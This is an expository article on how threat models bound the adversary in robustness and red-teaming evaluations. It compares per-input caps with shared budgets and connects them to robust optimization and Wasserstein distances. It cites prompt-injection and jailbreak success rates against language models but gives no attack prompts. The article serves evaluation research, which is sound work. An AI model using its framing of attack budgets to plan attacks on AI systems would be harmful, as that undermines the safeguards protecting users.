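# Per-input limits and shared budgets: how the adversary is bounded in red-teaming and robustness evaluations

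## What a threat model fixes in a robustness test

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, for flaws, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. In a robustness evaluation, the evaluator attacks a fixed set of test inputs and reports the share on which the system withstood the attack or failed. In older evaluations, the system is usually an image classifier and the attack is an adversarial example, often a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier name the wrong object. In newer ones, the system is a language model, and the attack may be a jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to comply with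 a harmful request) or a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof, where one successful attack shows that a weakness exists, however long the search took. But a percentage depends on how hard the adversary tried, and an adversary with enough freedom can defeat any model. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an adversary who may shift every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into the same solid grey, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) therefore treats tests with an unconstrained adversary as sanity checks, not as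 realistic scenarios. Any other test needs limits on the adversary, and the evaluator has to state them.

A threat model states what the adversary wants, what access it has and how much effort it may spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it slightly differently, into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Their example is a defence claimed to be robust to changes of size 1.5 or less on some measure of distance. An attack that needs a larger change, or whose changes are measured differently, may be useful to the field, but it does not break the defence because the claim does not cover it.

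The adversary's goal determines what counts as a success. For a malware detector, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not the reverse. For a language model, the evaluator needs a rule that separates harmful compliance from refusal or nonsense, and a judge (a person or another model) to apply it. Access covers what the adversary knows about the system and which parts it can interact with. An adversary with white-box access knows the whole system, including the model's internal parameters. One with black-box access knows little or nothing about how the system works and can only send queries and read the answers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

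Effort is the remaining part, and the rest of the subject turns on it.

### Effort as distance and effort as attempts

For images, the usual measure of the adversary's effort is the distance between the original picture and the altered one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks classifiers under fixed limits on this distance. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best-known limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the adversary may change every pixel, but none by more than eight steps. A second ranking uses a limit of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixels, which allows the adversary to change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. Both limits come from earlier work, in which researchers chose them so that the picture's true label should stay the same.

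The distance limit in these tests bounds how much the adversary may change the picture, but not how long it may compute. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of search but not 1,000.

For language models, the common measure of an attacker's budget is the number of attempts at a prompt. A model usually samples its answers at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports on five prompt-injection tasks tried on an agent that ran on a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. VentureBeat reports a larger increase from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Against that model in a graphical interface, without safeguards,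 the success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Because the rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, it is hard to interpret without that number. In a newer test by the security firm Gray Swan, for example, The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts.

### A test result as a summary of break costs

Behind both measures lies the same quantity. The break cost of an input is the least effort that makes a given system fail on it. For a classifier f, an image x with true label y and a distance D, it is

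c(x) = the smallest D(x, x′) over all altered images x′ with f(x′) ≠ y.

Carlini and colleagues list the average or median of this minimum distance as one accepted way to define robustness. For a prompt, the equivalent measure is the number of attempts up to and including the first success. Each input in the test set has its own value, and together these values contain nearly everything this kind of test can establish about the system.

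Suppose, for illustration, that ten test images have these break costs, in pixel steps:

0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14, 20, 28.

The classifier gets the image that needs a change of 0 steps wrong without any attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack the threat model allows. If the adversary may change each image by up to 8 steps, it succeeds on the five images that need 8 steps or fewer, and robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy is 70% at a limit of 4 and 20% at a limit of 16. If an attack searches for the smallest successful change, the evaluator doesn't need to rerun it for each limit. Carlini and colleagues describe how to sort the examples by the size of that change and move a threshold along the list to find the accuracy at every limit.

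Computing the smallest change that makes a large network misclassify an image is infeasible, so evaluators run the best attacks they have and record the size of the change those attacks needed. A better attack might have succeeded with a smaller change, so the recorded sizes are upper bounds, and so is the robust accuracy computed from them. The RobustBench ranking relies on AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each one runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Its top entry at a limit of 8/255, a model from March 2021, classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack. A further attack lowered the second figure to 66.56%. That difference is tiny, but Croce and colleagues warn that a badly chosen attack can make a weak model look strong.

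The corresponding number for prompts is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attack succeeds. The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, it suggests a share of attacks, whereas the figure normally counts goals. A prompt on which 24 attempts fail and the 25th works counts as one success. Writing ASR@N for the share of prompts broken within N attempts each makes the number of attempts explicit. In terms of the list, ASR@N is the share of prompts whose break cost is N or less, just as robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of images whose break cost exceeds ε.

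If an attack on a given prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the number of attempts needed to break that prompt varies from run to run, and the chance that N attempts are enough is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.01, the adversary has about even odds of success within 69 attempts. The list then contains either probabilities or the attempt counts observed in one run, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

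Other published metrics summarize the list differently. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports the share of cases broken within five attempts and the average number of attempts used, counting every failure as five. Neither figure distinguishes a case that would have been broken on the sixth attempt from one that would never have been broken. CAISI's average of 57% also omits detail, since some of the five tasks behind it succeeded far more often than that and others far less.

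### Size and shape

So far only the limit on the adversary's effort has varied, such as 4, 8 or 16 pixel steps or 1, 25 or 200 attempts. For a single system, raising the limit can only break more inputs. Carlini and colleagues use this to check the tester's work, because an attack whose success rate falls when its limit rises must contain a mistake.

A threat model also fixes how the adversary may distribute its effort over the inputs. Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the effort it spends on each of n test inputs. Under a per-input cap, each eᵢ can be at most ε. Under a shared budget, only the sum e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ is limited, to at most B, and the adversary may spend any amount of that budget on a single input. Some authors state a shared budget as a limit of B/n on the average effort per input, which is equivalent.

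On the ten images above, a cap of 8 steps per image allows the adversary 80 steps in total, but it can use only 17 of them productively. Those 17 steps are enough for the five easiest images, and steps left over from one image can't be used on another. If the adversary can instead pool the 80 steps, it can start with the easiest images and succeed on nine of them in 72 steps. The last image needs 28 steps, and only 8 remain. An evaluation can also combine a per-image cap with a shared budget.

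| Limit on the adversary | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At most 8 steps on each image | 5 | 50% |
| 80 steps in total | 9 | 10% |
| At most 16 on each image and 80 in total | 8 | 20% |
| At most 16 on each image and 30 in total | 6 | 40% |

In the third row, the cap rules out the image that needs 20, even though the budget would cover it. In the fourth row, the budget runs out first. When every broken image counts the same, the number broken under both limits is always the smaller of the numbers that the cap and the budget would allow separately. These results assume that the adversary knows in advance how much of the budget each image needs. Someone who attacks prompts learns how much a prompt needs only by trying it, and will waste part of the budget.

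The first two rows describe the same classifier and the same average allowance of 8 steps per image, but robust accuracy is 50% in the first and 10% in the second. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, call the threat model in the first row pointwise and the one in the second distributional (a Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into another). The distributional adversary is stronger at an equal limit because it can slightly change the images close to the classifier's decision boundary and save the rest of its budget for those farther away. They also noticed that earlier papers had used the distributional model to motivate a training method but had tested the resulting networks with pointwise attacks.

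The same choice exists for prompts. An evaluator with 100 test prompts can allow the attacker ten attempts on each, or 1,000 attempts to divide among them freely. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* takes the first approach, allowing five attempts per query. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming model, includes a test that is closer to the second. The attacker works through ten tasks, applies lessons from each attempt to later ones, and chooses which task to attack next.

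The limits on an adversary's effort resemble the uncertainty set in robust optimization, the study of decisions that must hold up under every disturbance within stated limits. The uncertainty set is the set of those disturbances. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, introduce it through an investor who does not know next month's returns and wants a portfolio that avoids a loss for every combination of returns in a given set. In a robustness test, the AI system takes the place of the portfolio and the attack takes the place of the market. The parallel is loose in one respect, because the investor wants a portfolio that never fails within the set, whereas a robustness test counts how often an existing system fails. Bertsimas and colleagues, too, discuss both the structure and the size of the set.

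With only two inputs, one can draw the sets with e₁ on one axis and e₂ on the other. A cap of 8 on each input gives a square with sides of 8, which is why robust optimization calls it a box set. A shared budget of 16 gives a triangle that reaches 16 on each axis and contains the square. Adding a cap of 12 on each input to this budget cuts off the triangle's two sharp corners. One of the investor's uncertainty sets also combines individual caps with a shared budget. No return may fall below its own stated worst value, and the falls, each measured as a fraction of its worst possible fall, may add up to no more than Γ, the "budget of uncertainty" in Bertsimas and Sim's method.

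In a safety evaluation, a per-input cap seems natural where something checks each input separately, such as a person who would notice a badly distorted picture or a service that locks an account after ten refusals. A shared budget seems natural where the attacker has a limited amount of money or time and is satisfied if the attack succeeds on any few inputs. Many deployments have some of both. Evaluators should choose deliberately, because changing only the type of limit may reverse the ranking of two systems.

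## Caps and budgets in robust optimization

Robust optimization has a longer record with this choice than AI evaluation does, and much of it concerns a single linear constraint, a requirement that a weighted sum stay below a limit:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

A decision-maker chooses the x's. The a's, or coefficients, come from data that may be wrong. Each coefficient lies within âᵢ of its nominal value, which is the best estimate of it.

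Suppose a van may carry at most 215 kg, and five crates are labelled 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 kg. Each crate may be up to 10% heavier or lighter than its label. Here aᵢ is the weight of crate i, and xᵢ is 1 if that crate is loaded and 0 if not. The labels add up to 200 kg, so all five crates fit with 15 kg to spare. Whether 15 kg is enough depends on how many labels can be badly wrong at once.

Coefficient i alone can add at most dᵢ = âᵢ|xᵢ| to the total, which for the five crates is 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 kg. A robust solution leaves a gap between the nominal total and the limit. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) calls this gap the protection of the constraint. Each uncertainty set below implies a different amount of protection.

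Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 problems from the NETLIB test collection. They found that slight changes to the data could make an ordinary optimal solution severely violate its constraints.

### Soyster's box

The oldest approach comes from Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). When the coefficients lie in intervals, it amounts to assuming that they all take their worst values at once, so the protection is the full sum d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

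For the van, that sum is 20 kg. The worst-case load of 220 kg exceeds the limit, so at least one crate has to stay behind. Leaving out the 20 kg crate lowers the worst case to 198 kg.

This is the per-input cap from the robustness test in another setting. The solution can't fail while the data stay within their intervals, and the problem remains linear, so ordinary software can solve it. The complaint is that the decision-maker gives up too much for this protection. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call the approach "extremely conservative", because the coefficients of a constraint are not usually all at their worst at once.

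In *Uncertain Linear Optimization Problems and Their Robust Counterparts*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2021) know of only two publications on the subject in the two decades after Soyster's note. Work resumed around 1997, largely with sets smaller than the box.

### Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid

Let ζᵢ be the deviation of coefficient i as a fraction of its largest possible deviation, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The box allows every combination of such values. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid instead limits the sum of their squares:

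ζ₁² + ζ₂² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω².

This is a kind of shared budget, since a large deviation in one coefficient leaves less room for the rest. The worst case within it spreads the deviations in proportion to the dᵢ, and the protection comes to

Ω √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²).

If the deviations are independent and average zero, the standard deviation of the total error is at most this square root, so Ω is roughly the number of standard deviations the solution can absorb. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski compare this to engineers' habit of assuming that a random quantity "never" exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. More exactly, the probability of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2). An Ω of about 3.03 keeps it below 1%, and 5.26 keeps it below one in a million.

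These values of Ω don't depend on the number of coefficients, so the ellipsoid needs much less protection than the box in large problems. With 100 coefficients that can each add 1 to the total, the box needs a protection of 100, and the ellipsoid needs about 30 for a 1% risk. With 10,000 such coefficients, the figures are 10,000 and about 300.

For the five crates, the ellipsoid requires more protection than the box. The square root is about 9.5 kg, so a 1% risk requires nearly 29 kg of protection, although the crates can't exceed their labels by more than 20 kg in total. This happens because the ellipsoid doesn't cap each crate's error separately. With an Ω of 3.03, it includes a case in which the 60 kg crate is 18 kg too heavy, three times the largest error considered possible. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski correct this by keeping only the part of the ellipsoid that lies inside the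 box, and they prove that the probability bound still holds. But with nine or fewer coefficients, an ellipsoid with this Ω contains the whole box, so the corrected method gives the same protection as Soyster's.

The ellipsoid may contain none of the outcomes that can occur. Suppose each of n coefficients independently deviates by its full amount, up or down with equal probability. The squared deviations, each measured relative to its maximum, then always sum to n. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that if Ω is 6 and there are more than 36 coefficients, every possible outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, yet the probability of a violation is below one in ten million. The constraint fails only when most of the deviations push the total the same way, which independent deviations rarely do. The ellipsoid is therefore better understood as a way to calculate a sufficient gap than as a description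 of what may happen. That calculation relies on the deviations being random, and an adversary who picks them can make them all push the same way.

The ellipsoid also requires more computation, because its square root turns a linear problem into a conic quadratic one, though computers can still solve it efficiently. Bertsimas and Sim consider the ellipsoid particularly unattractive for decisions in whole numbers, such as which crates to load.

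### Bertsimas and Sim's budget

Bertsimas and Sim return to straight-edged sets but limit how many coefficients can go wrong. They assume that at most Γ of the n uncertain coefficients take their worst values while the others stay nominal, and they require the constraint to hold whichever Γ coefficients those are. When Γ is a whole number, the protection function is

β(x, Γ) = the largest total of any Γ of the terms d₁, …, dₙ.

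Setting Γ = 0 gives no protection, and setting Γ = n gives Soyster's box. If Γ is not a whole number, one further coefficient deviates by the fractional part of Γ times its maximum deviation. The van's worst-case load rises with Γ as follows.

| Γ | Protection | Worst-case load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 kg | 200 kg |
| 1 | 6 kg | 206 kg |
| 2 | 6 + 5 = 11 kg | 211 kg |
| 2.5 | 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 kg | 213 kg |
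| 3 | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 kg | 215 kg |
| 4 | 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 kg | 218 kg |
| 5 (the box) | 20 kg | 220 kg |

At Γ = 3, all five crates can go. At Γ = 4, one has to stay.

To see why the worst case always takes the largest terms, let zᵢ be the share of its maximum by which coefficient i deviates in the harmful direction. An adversary who wants to overload the van would choose these shares to

maximize d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + … + dₙzₙ, where every zᵢ is between 0 and 1 and z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ Γ.

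Moving budget from a smaller term to a larger one that is still below its cap raises the total. The adversary therefore fills the largest term to its cap, then the next largest, until the budget runs out.

The adversary moves on to the second term only because the first has reached its cap. People usually call this a budget set, but it also caps every coefficient, so it combines both kinds of limit, as two rows of the earlier table of ten images did. Without the caps, an adversary with three units would put them all on the heaviest crate and make it 18 kg too heavy, which is worse than the 15 kg in the table.

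The adversary chooses its targets in a different order, however. In the linear constraint, harm grows in proportion to effort, so the adversary starts with the coefficients that do the most harm per unit of effort. In a robustness test, every broken input counts the same, so the adversary starts with the inputs that take the least effort to break.

### How the dual keeps the problem linear

The protection function is awkward to put into an optimization problem because the decision x determines which terms are largest. One could write a separate inequality for every possible choice of Γ coefficients. This takes ten inequalities for three out of five crates, but about 3 × 10³⁸ for 34 out of 200 coefficients.

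Bertsimas and Sim avoid this with linear programming duality, which replaces a maximization by a minimization with the same answer. Put a price q on each unit of the adversary's budget. For each coefficient, let pᵢ be a number, zero or more, that covers whatever part of dᵢ exceeds the price, so that q + pᵢ ≥ dᵢ. Then, however the adversary divides its budget,

d₁z₁ + … + dₙzₙ ≤ (q + p₁)z₁ + … + (q + pₙ)zₙ ≤ Γq + p₁ + … + pₙ.

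The second step uses both limits. The z's add up to at most Γ, which gives the term Γq, and no single zᵢ exceeds 1, which gives the sum of the p's. Any q ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on the harm. For the crates at Γ = 3, setting q to 5 kg gives a bound of 15 + 1 = 16 kg. Setting q to 4 kg gives 12 + 2 + 1 = 15 kg, which is the true worst case. By duality, the bound from the best q always equals the true worst case.

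The robust constraint is therefore

nominal total + Γq + p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ b,

together with the inequalities q + pᵢ ≥ dᵢ. The software chooses q and the p's along with x. If it finds any values that satisfy these inequalities, the worst case fits under the limit too. Everything in them is linear once a few more linear inequalities take care of the absolute values |xᵢ|. The method therefore also works for whole-number decisions, which need no new kind of software.

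### The probability of a violation

More than Γ coefficients may deviate, and the constraint may still hold, because some deviations are small and some go in the harmless direction. Bertsimas and Sim assume that the deviations are independent and that each is symmetric, meaning equally likely to be a given amount above or below the nominal value. They need no other information about the distribution. The probability of a violation is then at most

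exp(−Γ²/2n).

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski prove the same bound but replace symmetry with the weaker assumption that each deviation averages zero. Both proofs require the deviations to be independent.

Bertsimas and Sim also derive a tighter bound for symmetric deviations. Let ν = (Γ + n)/2, let m be ν rounded down, and let μ be the fractional part that this removes. For Γ of at least 1, the probability of a violation is at most

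B(n, Γ) = [(1 − μ)·C(n, m) + C(n, m+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. When ν is a whole number, this is simply the chance that n tosses of a fair coin give at least ν heads. The coin appears because the hardest case has equal terms and coefficients that always deviate fully, up or down with equal probability. For the deviations to add up to Γ in that case, at least (n + Γ)/2 of them must go up. No bound that uses only n and Γ can improve on this one there.

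For the van at Γ = 3, the exponential bound is 41%. The binomial bound is the chance of at least four heads in five tosses, 6/32 or about 19%. If each crate is equally likely to be exactly 10% too heavy or 10% too light, the true probability is only about 6%, because the load exceeds 215 kg in just 2 of the 32 cases, when all five crates are too heavy or when all except the 20 kg one are. The binomial bound is higher because it must hold for any set of weights, including five equal ones.

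To guide the choice of Γ, Bertsimas and Sim calculated the value that keeps the probability of a violation below 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from the exponential bound | Γ from the binomial bound | Share of n, binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

For large n, the binomial column is close to 1 + 2.33√n, where 2.33 appears because a normally distributed quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. The necessary Γ grows with the square root of the number of coefficients, so it becomes a smaller share of that number as n increases.

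With five coefficients, the only safe choice is Γ = 5, the box, so a budget offers no gain over it. The chance that five fair coins all come up heads is 1/32, or 3.1%, so a solution that fails only in that case already misses the 1% target. With ten coefficients, the probability that all ten go up together is about 0.1%, which a decision-maker can ignore. Exactly nine go up in ten further outcomes, and including these brings the probability to 1.07%, which is why Γ = 8 just misses the target and the table lists 8.2.

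The bound depends on the number of independent sources of error. If a few common causes move all the coefficients, Bertsimas and Sim apply Γ to the causes, and the number of causes replaces n in the bound.

### The price of robustness

Extra protection usually means a worse result when the data turn out to be right. Bertsimas and Sim use the term "price of robustness" for the trade-off between this loss and the probability of a violation. They first measured it on a larger version of the van problem, where the aim was to load the most valuable selection from 200 items, with a weight limit of 4,000 and an error of up to 10% in each weight.

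| Γ | Bound on the probability of a violation | Best value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5,592 | – |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 70.7 | 0.00004% | 5,432 | 2.86% |
| The box | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Full protection lowers the value by 5.5%. Accepting a risk of about half a percent lowers it by only 1.54%, and keeping the risk below one in a million lowers it by about half as much as full protection does.

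The saving was very small for PILOT4, a NETLIB problem in which no constraint has more than 29 uncertain coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim let those coefficients vary by up to 2%. Full protection raised the cost by 7.11%, and accepting a 2.3% probability of violation lowered the increase only to 6.90%. They attribute the small saving to the low number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint, as the table for 1% would suggest.

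Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski compare all three sets on one investment problem, with 199 risky assets and a bank account that pays 5%. They look for the highest profit that the investor has at most a 0.5% chance of missing. Under the box, every risky asset does worse than the bank, so all the money stays in the bank and earns 5%. The budget set gives 10.1%, and the ellipsoid within the box gives 12.0%. The ellipsoid within the box gives a higher profit because, at the same probability bound, it lies strictly inside the budget set. The advantage of the budget set is that the resulting problem is linear.

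Both figures were cautious. In a simulation where every return took one of its two extreme values, the investor missed the promised profit 10 times less often than the permitted 0.5% with the ellipsoid, and 50 times less often with the budget set. The bounds have to cover every distribution that meets the assumptions, so they are loose for most of them. Using the simulation to choose the budget lowered it from 45.9 to 30.3 and raised the profit from 10.1% to almost 14%, with a measured risk of 0.42%. That gain is only as reliable as the simulated distribution.

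A more conservative uncertainty set can also help when the data contain errors that the model does not account for. Bertsimas and colleagues built portfolios of ten assets from 300 past monthly returns. On the original data, the budget set's portfolios looked conservative compared with those from an ellipsoid. After random changes of up to 2% to every past return, the budget set's results barely changed, while the ellipsoid's became substantially worse.

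In these examples, a larger set mostly means a smaller profit, but it can also change the decision entirely. Bertsimas and Sim took 150 shares from an example by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in which the shares with higher expected returns are also riskier. With no protection, the best plan puts everything into the share with the highest expected return, 20%, and has about even odds of losing 9%. As Γ rises, the investor spreads the money out, and for Γ from 17 to 41 holds all 150 shares, with less in the riskier ones. Above 41, the portfolio abruptly switches back to a single share, this time the safest, which is also the solution under the box. Spreading money protects an investor when some shares fall and others don't, but not when all of them fall as far as they can.

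In 10,000 simulated years, the spread-out portfolio had an expected profit of 16.8%, against 15.0% for the box's single share, and its returns varied about half as much. Its lowest profit in any of those years was 12.5%, almost the same as the 12.7% that the single share earns at its worst. But if all 150 shares fell to their lowest values together, the spread-out portfolio would earn only about 1.4%. Which of the two is safer depends on whether anything can push all the shares down at once.

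## One limit per input or one budget for the whole test set

Under a per-input cap, the adversary in a robustness test breaks every input within reach, but under a total budget B it has to choose its targets. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that this choice is a fractional knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable goods when one may take part of an item. Each input is an item worth one error, and its size is the amount of perturbation needed to break it.

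### Cheapest inputs first

Let cᵢ be the break cost of input i and vᵢ the share of that input that the adversary breaks. The adversary wants to

maximize v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, where every vᵢ is between 0 and 1 and c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ ≤ B.

As with the ten images earlier, it does best by taking the cheapest inputs first.

A price on the budget, like the one in Bertsimas and Sim's method, confirms that nothing beats this. Let t be the value of one unit of budget, measured in broken inputs. For any positive t, the number of broken inputs is at most

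tB + max(0, 1 − tc₁) + … + max(0, 1 − tcₙ),

because each broken input counts as 1, and 1 is never more than tcᵢ + max(0, 1 − tcᵢ). The lowest bound over all t equals the true worst case.

The adversary can break a share of an input because Ho-Nguyen and Wright treat the test set as a probability distribution in which each input carries some weight, and the adversary may move only part of that weight. This is like attacking an image on some of the occasions when it appears and not on others. When all inputs weigh the same, the adversary splits at most one of them, the one on which the budget runs out. Counting only whole inputs therefore changes the result by less than one input.

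Knapsack problems usually become hard when the items can't be split. This one stays easy because every input is worth the same, so the best k inputs to attack are always the k that take the least effort. If some failures did more harm than others for the same effort, the adversary would look for the most harm per unit of effort, and the problem would again be hard when inputs can't be split.

### Two systems that change places

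Suppose two systems face the same ten inputs. To break System A, an attacker needs 1 unit of budget on each of four inputs and 10 units on each of the other six. System B takes 3 units to break on each input.

| Limit on the adversary | Broken inputs of A | Broken inputs of B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 on each input | 4 | 0 | B |
| 20 in total | 5 | 6 | A |

Both limits allow an average of 2 per input. Under the cap, the adversary gets nowhere with B, because every input needs 3. With a pooled budget of 20, it breaks six inputs of B for 18. Against A, it breaks the four cheap inputs for 4 and one expensive input for 10, and the remaining 6 are too little for another. Allowing split inputs gives 5.6 for A and about 6.7 for B, so the ranking is the same. (For A, a price of t = 1/10 gives the bound 2 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.6.)

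The two rules depend on different features of the list. Whether the adversary can break six inputs under a cap depends only on the sixth-lowest break cost, which is 10 for A and 3 for B. Under a shared budget, it depends on the sum of the six lowest, which is 24 for A and 18 for B. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove a general version of this. If ε is the limit on average effort, the worst-case error rate stays at or below a share ρ exactly when

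ρ × (the average of the lowest ρ share of the break costs) ≥ ε.

That average is the conditional value-at-risk of the break costs, a measure from finance of how bad the worst cases are on average. With ρ at 60%, the left side is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for A and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for B, so an average limit of 2 keeps A's error rate at or below 60%, but not B's.

Robust accuracy under a cap also doesn't depend on how far break costs lie above the cap. If B's ten break costs were 30 instead of 3, its robust accuracy would still be 100% under a cap of 2, but would rise from 40% to 100% under the total budget of 20. This difference matters when choosing a classifier by its worst-case performance. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, among the classifiers with the fewest errors on unaltered data, a sufficiently small shared budget favours the one with the highest minimum break cost over the inputs it classifies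 correctly. Under a small cap, these classifiers all score the same if the break costs of their correctly classified inputs all exceed the cap.

However, the reversal between A and B depends on the size of the limit as well as on whether it is per-input or shared. Raising the per-input cap from 2 to 3 makes B fail on all ten inputs, while A still fails on only four. Under a shared budget, A fails on more inputs than B at a total of 14, the two tie from 15 to 17, and B fails on more from 18 until the budget reaches 64, when both fail on all ten. Either rule can therefore favour either system. The two rules rank the systems in opposite orders when the average allowance per input is at least 1.8 and below 3.

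### The Wasserstein ball

The cap and the total budget are the two ends of a family of limits. To define it, treat the test set as a distribution with a weight of 1/n on each input. An attack moves this weight to other places, and a transport plan records how much goes where. The Wasserstein distance of order p between the original distribution P and the altered distribution Q is

W_p(P, Q) = (the lowest possible average of distance^p over all transport plans from P to Q)^(1/p).

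The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of P. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, treat inputs with different true labels as infinitely far apart, so the adversary can alter an image but not its true label. Robust accuracy is then the classifier's lowest accuracy over all distributions in the ball.

If the adversary moves each input whole, by a distance eᵢ, the limit becomes

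e₁^p + e₂^p + … + eₙ^p ≤ nε^p.

A Wasserstein limit of order 1 is the shared budget, which limits the average movement to ε. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the order-2 version as a limit on the root-mean-square movement. The knapsack argument still applies at order p, but with the distance needed to break each input raised to the power p.

At order infinity, the Wasserstein distance is the largest distance that any of the weight has to travel, so the limit caps each input's movement at ε. The same cap follows from the finite orders, where an adversary that uses its whole budget on a single input can move it by at most n^(1/p) × ε, which approaches ε as p increases. Conversely, an attack that moves every input by at most ε satisfies the limit at every order. In Le and colleagues' formulation, a single transport constraint links all the inputs at finite orders. At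 order infinity, a separate distance limit for each input replaces it, so the problem splits into n independent ones.

For ten inputs and a radius of 2, the family looks like this.

| Order | Limit on the ten movements | Furthest one whole input can move | Broken inputs of A | Broken inputs of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum at most 20 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | Sum of squares at most 40 | 6.3 | 4 | 4 |
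| 4 | Sum of fourth powers at most 160 | 3.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Infinity | Each at most 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

At order 2, breaking an input of B uses 9 of the 40 units and breaking one of A's harder inputs would use 100, so the adversary breaks four inputs of each system. At higher orders, large movements use more of the budget, so the adversary can break fewer and fewer of B's inputs, which each require a movement of 3.

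The number of broken inputs never rises from one row to the next. This is because the distance W_p never decreases as p increases, so a ball of lower order contains the ball of higher order with the same radius (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021, *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*). Bai and colleagues call the order an index of "image-wise flexibility". Using the same search method and a radius of 8/255, Le and colleagues measured accuracies of 58.5% at order infinity and 12.9% at order 1 for one CIFAR-10 network.

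The link between order infinity and the cap holds for average loss as well as for error counts. Kuhn and colleagues' survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the worst average loss over an order-infinity ball equals the average of the worst losses within reach of each input. Developers minimize this average of worst losses in adversarial training, where a network learns from altered examples.

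Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study a system that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and is scored by squared error, so larger errors count for more. They prove that for every order p from 2 to infinity, the worst case is an attack in which each sample has its own budget and the list of budgets obeys one overall limit of order p. At order infinity, every sample gets the full ε. At order 2, the adversary does best by dividing the budget in proportion to the existing errors. Suppose two samples have errors of 1 and 3, one unit of budget adds 1 to an error, and ε is 1. Equal budgets raise the errors to 2 and 4, for a mean squared error of 10. The order-2 adversary instead adds about 0.45 and 1.34, for a mean squared error of about 10.5.

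Below order 2, the worst-case squared error is infinite. At order 1, for example, the adversary can move a share ε/s of the weight by a distance s. This uses ε of the budget whatever s is, but the squared error it adds grows roughly in proportion to s, without limit. This can't happen if the evaluation counts errors instead, because each input can contribute at most one.

### When no limit can change the ranking

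Sometimes the choice of limit can't affect which system looks safer. If we sort the effort needed to break each system on each input from lowest to highest, we get a₁, …, aₙ for system A and b₁, …, bₙ for system B. When aₖ ≥ bₖ for every k, A does at least as well as B under any per-input limit and any shared budget.

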